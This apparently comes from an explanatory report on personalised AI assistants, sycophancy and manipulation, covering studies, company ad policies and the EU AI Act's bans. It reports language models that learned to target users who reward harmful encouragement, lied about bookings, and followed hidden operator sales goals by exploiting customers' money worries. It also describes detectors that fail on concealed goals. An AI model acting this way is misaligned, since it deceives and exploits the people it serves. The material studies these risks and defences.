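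Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed a more serious version of this with simulated users. They trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up in conversations that included personal problems and travel bookings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the models learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal this behaviour.

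The attempted remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model had classified as harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about whether a booking had gone through, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking.

Other language models supplied all the feedback, so nobody has shown that real users would produce the same result. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters even if only a few real people give such feedback. Their models had no individual preference vectors, but they expect models tuned to individual users to make the problem worse. They also trained models on conversations of up to ten steps, but found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps because the training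 was unstable. The slower steering that Carroll and colleagues describe therefore has less experimental support than the targeting of people who reward flattery.

More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Putting conversations with a different person there also raised it, while long analytical text slightly reduced it. Some of the effect may therefore come from the personal tone of the preceding text rather than from facts about the particular user.

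The effect also depends on the model and how it stores information. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building profiles. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the original chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. A preference vector condenses a person's history even further, which is some reason for concern, but these studies tested written information, not vectors.

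Tuning can add to the problem, as Kirk and colleagues found when both of their tuned models became more sycophantic.

### Five days of personalised advice

*Tailored to you* gives better evidence about real people over several days, though not about hidden attempts to influence them. It analysed 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the model remembered nothing between sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a description based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality.

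Participants in all three groups felt closer to the model over time and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on these changes. In a final test, participants could earn a bonus by suggesting plausible uses for a household object, and the AI offered some impossible ones. The personalised groups did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than the control group.

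People with personalised models were initially less willing than the control group to follow their model's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. They may have found it presumptuous for the model to seem to know them. But the memory group's model had no previous conversations to draw on in the first session, so the instructions to personalise may have put people off. The questionnaire group's willingness to follow advice later rose faster than the control group's.

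The result most relevant to manipulation is that disclosures of personal information increased faster in the memory group than in the control group, although participants did not report deeper or more intimate conversations. If this result holds up, a system that remembers people could collect more material for influencing them without their noticing. The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests, and the difference in the average number of disclosures, 3.34 against 3.04, fell just short of significance.

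These mostly reassuring results apply to a model whose goal was to help. In a pilot, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers changed its instructions for every group before the main study. They also told it to use what participants had stated and not to speculate further about them. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a model inferred someone's weaknesses or had a hidden goal.

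### Using what people state against them

A company can also manipulate users through sliders. It can choose a default that suits itself and rely on most people not to change it, as most MovieLens users didn't. It can also steer users through the labels. If a slider ran from "harsh" to "supportive", the writer might move it toward flattery, though she would have chosen candour if the labels had been "candid" and "flattering".

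People also disclose weaknesses directly. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether customer-service assistants would exploit such weaknesses. They recorded which option each of 15 models recommended in 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to accept a travel voucher or a refund. They then secretly instructed the model to promote the other option. In some messages the customer mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, and in matched messages they said the opposite.

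Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they had been told to sell, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to promote it. One model recommended a $420 refund in all 20 of its answers when it had no hidden goal, but with the goal, it told a customer that they should take a $150 voucher because money was tight. In the nine open-source models, the instruction to sell increased exploitation of the customer's financial situation by 10.4 points more when money was tight than when it wasn't.

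The models could choose an approach without a preference vector. They mostly offered distressed customers emotional relief, and presented costs as savings or investments to people who were short of money. This behaviour is avoidable, since GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not whether customers would have followed the advice. The difference matters because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covered public policy, finance and health, found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. But Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with hidden goals made participants' odds of choosing a worse option five to eight times higher, and participants still rated those advisers as helpful.

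Information that people state can therefore be at least as useful to a manipulator as information that a system infers. But the customer knows what they have disclosed and can choose not to mention it next time, which someone with a hidden inferred vector can't do.

### What companies do with chats

Some companies have already connected assistants to advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use conversations with its AI to personalise posts and ads. It said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics for ads. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

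OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free and Go plans in the United States. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers, and said users could turn off ad personalisation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads.

A promise that ads won't influence answers rules out the kind of hidden sales goal that Jiang and colleagues tested, at least when the goal is to sell an advertiser's products. It doesn't stop a company from using a conversation to decide which ad appears beside the answer. The writer could get honest comments on her draft and still see an ad for the publishing service when she felt most hopeful. Companies can also revise these policies after collecting years of conversations.

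### Safeguards that address different risks

Showing people their inferred weights makes some hidden influence easier to resist. If the writer knew the system had recorded that she likes praise, she could be more sceptical of praise that came just before an offer. But she couldn't learn from the weight alone what the company uses it for.

Rules can limit the purposes for which companies use inferred weights. For example, a company could be allowed to use a user's weights to write better answers but not to choose offers. European data protection law already requires companies to specify why they collect personal data, and gives people a right to object to profiling for direct marketing. Checking compliance is harder, since a user or regulator may see only the conversation.

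Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether an assistant promoting an option was exploiting the customer's situation. The best detector was 79% accurate from the reply alone, and 83% accurate when it also had the customer's message. Detecting whether the operator had set a hidden goal was much harder. When the instructions told the assistant to conceal the goal, detectors trained only on open sales goals did little better than chance. Training on several styles of instruction helped considerably, but Jiang and colleagues also suggest the simpler check of requiring operators to register their commercial goals with the platform.

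Deleting a user's preference vector protects them if the system also deletes the underlying history and stops inferring their preferences. Otherwise, the system could soon rebuild the vector from a few new choices. Deleting the vector also doesn't undo what a shared model has already learned from their ratings.

Separating preference data from advertising is probably the clearest protection against using the weights to sell things. It would not stop a system from flattering people or changing their preferences to earn better ratings, because neither requires an advertiser. To prevent this, developers would have to change what training rewards. They could ask users a week later whether an answer had helped, and reduce the influence of ratings that reward agreement when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and rebalancing preference data for this reason.

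### The EU ban and its threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some kinds of manipulation. One ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both require that the system materially distort a person's behaviour, but this doesn't have to be its objective, so the law can reach some cases that a definition based on intent would miss.

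Both bans also require that the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The customer who took the voucher would lose $270, which might be significant for someone who then couldn't pay the rent, but perhaps not for others. The writer's case would be harder to bring because a liking for praise isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, and the cost of one publishing service may be too small to count. Under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

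That text does allow for harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could in principle act against an assistant that had worn down someone's judgement through years of flattery. But the regulator would have to show that the assistant caused the change, and the user's ratings would probably show that the user was satisfied throughout.
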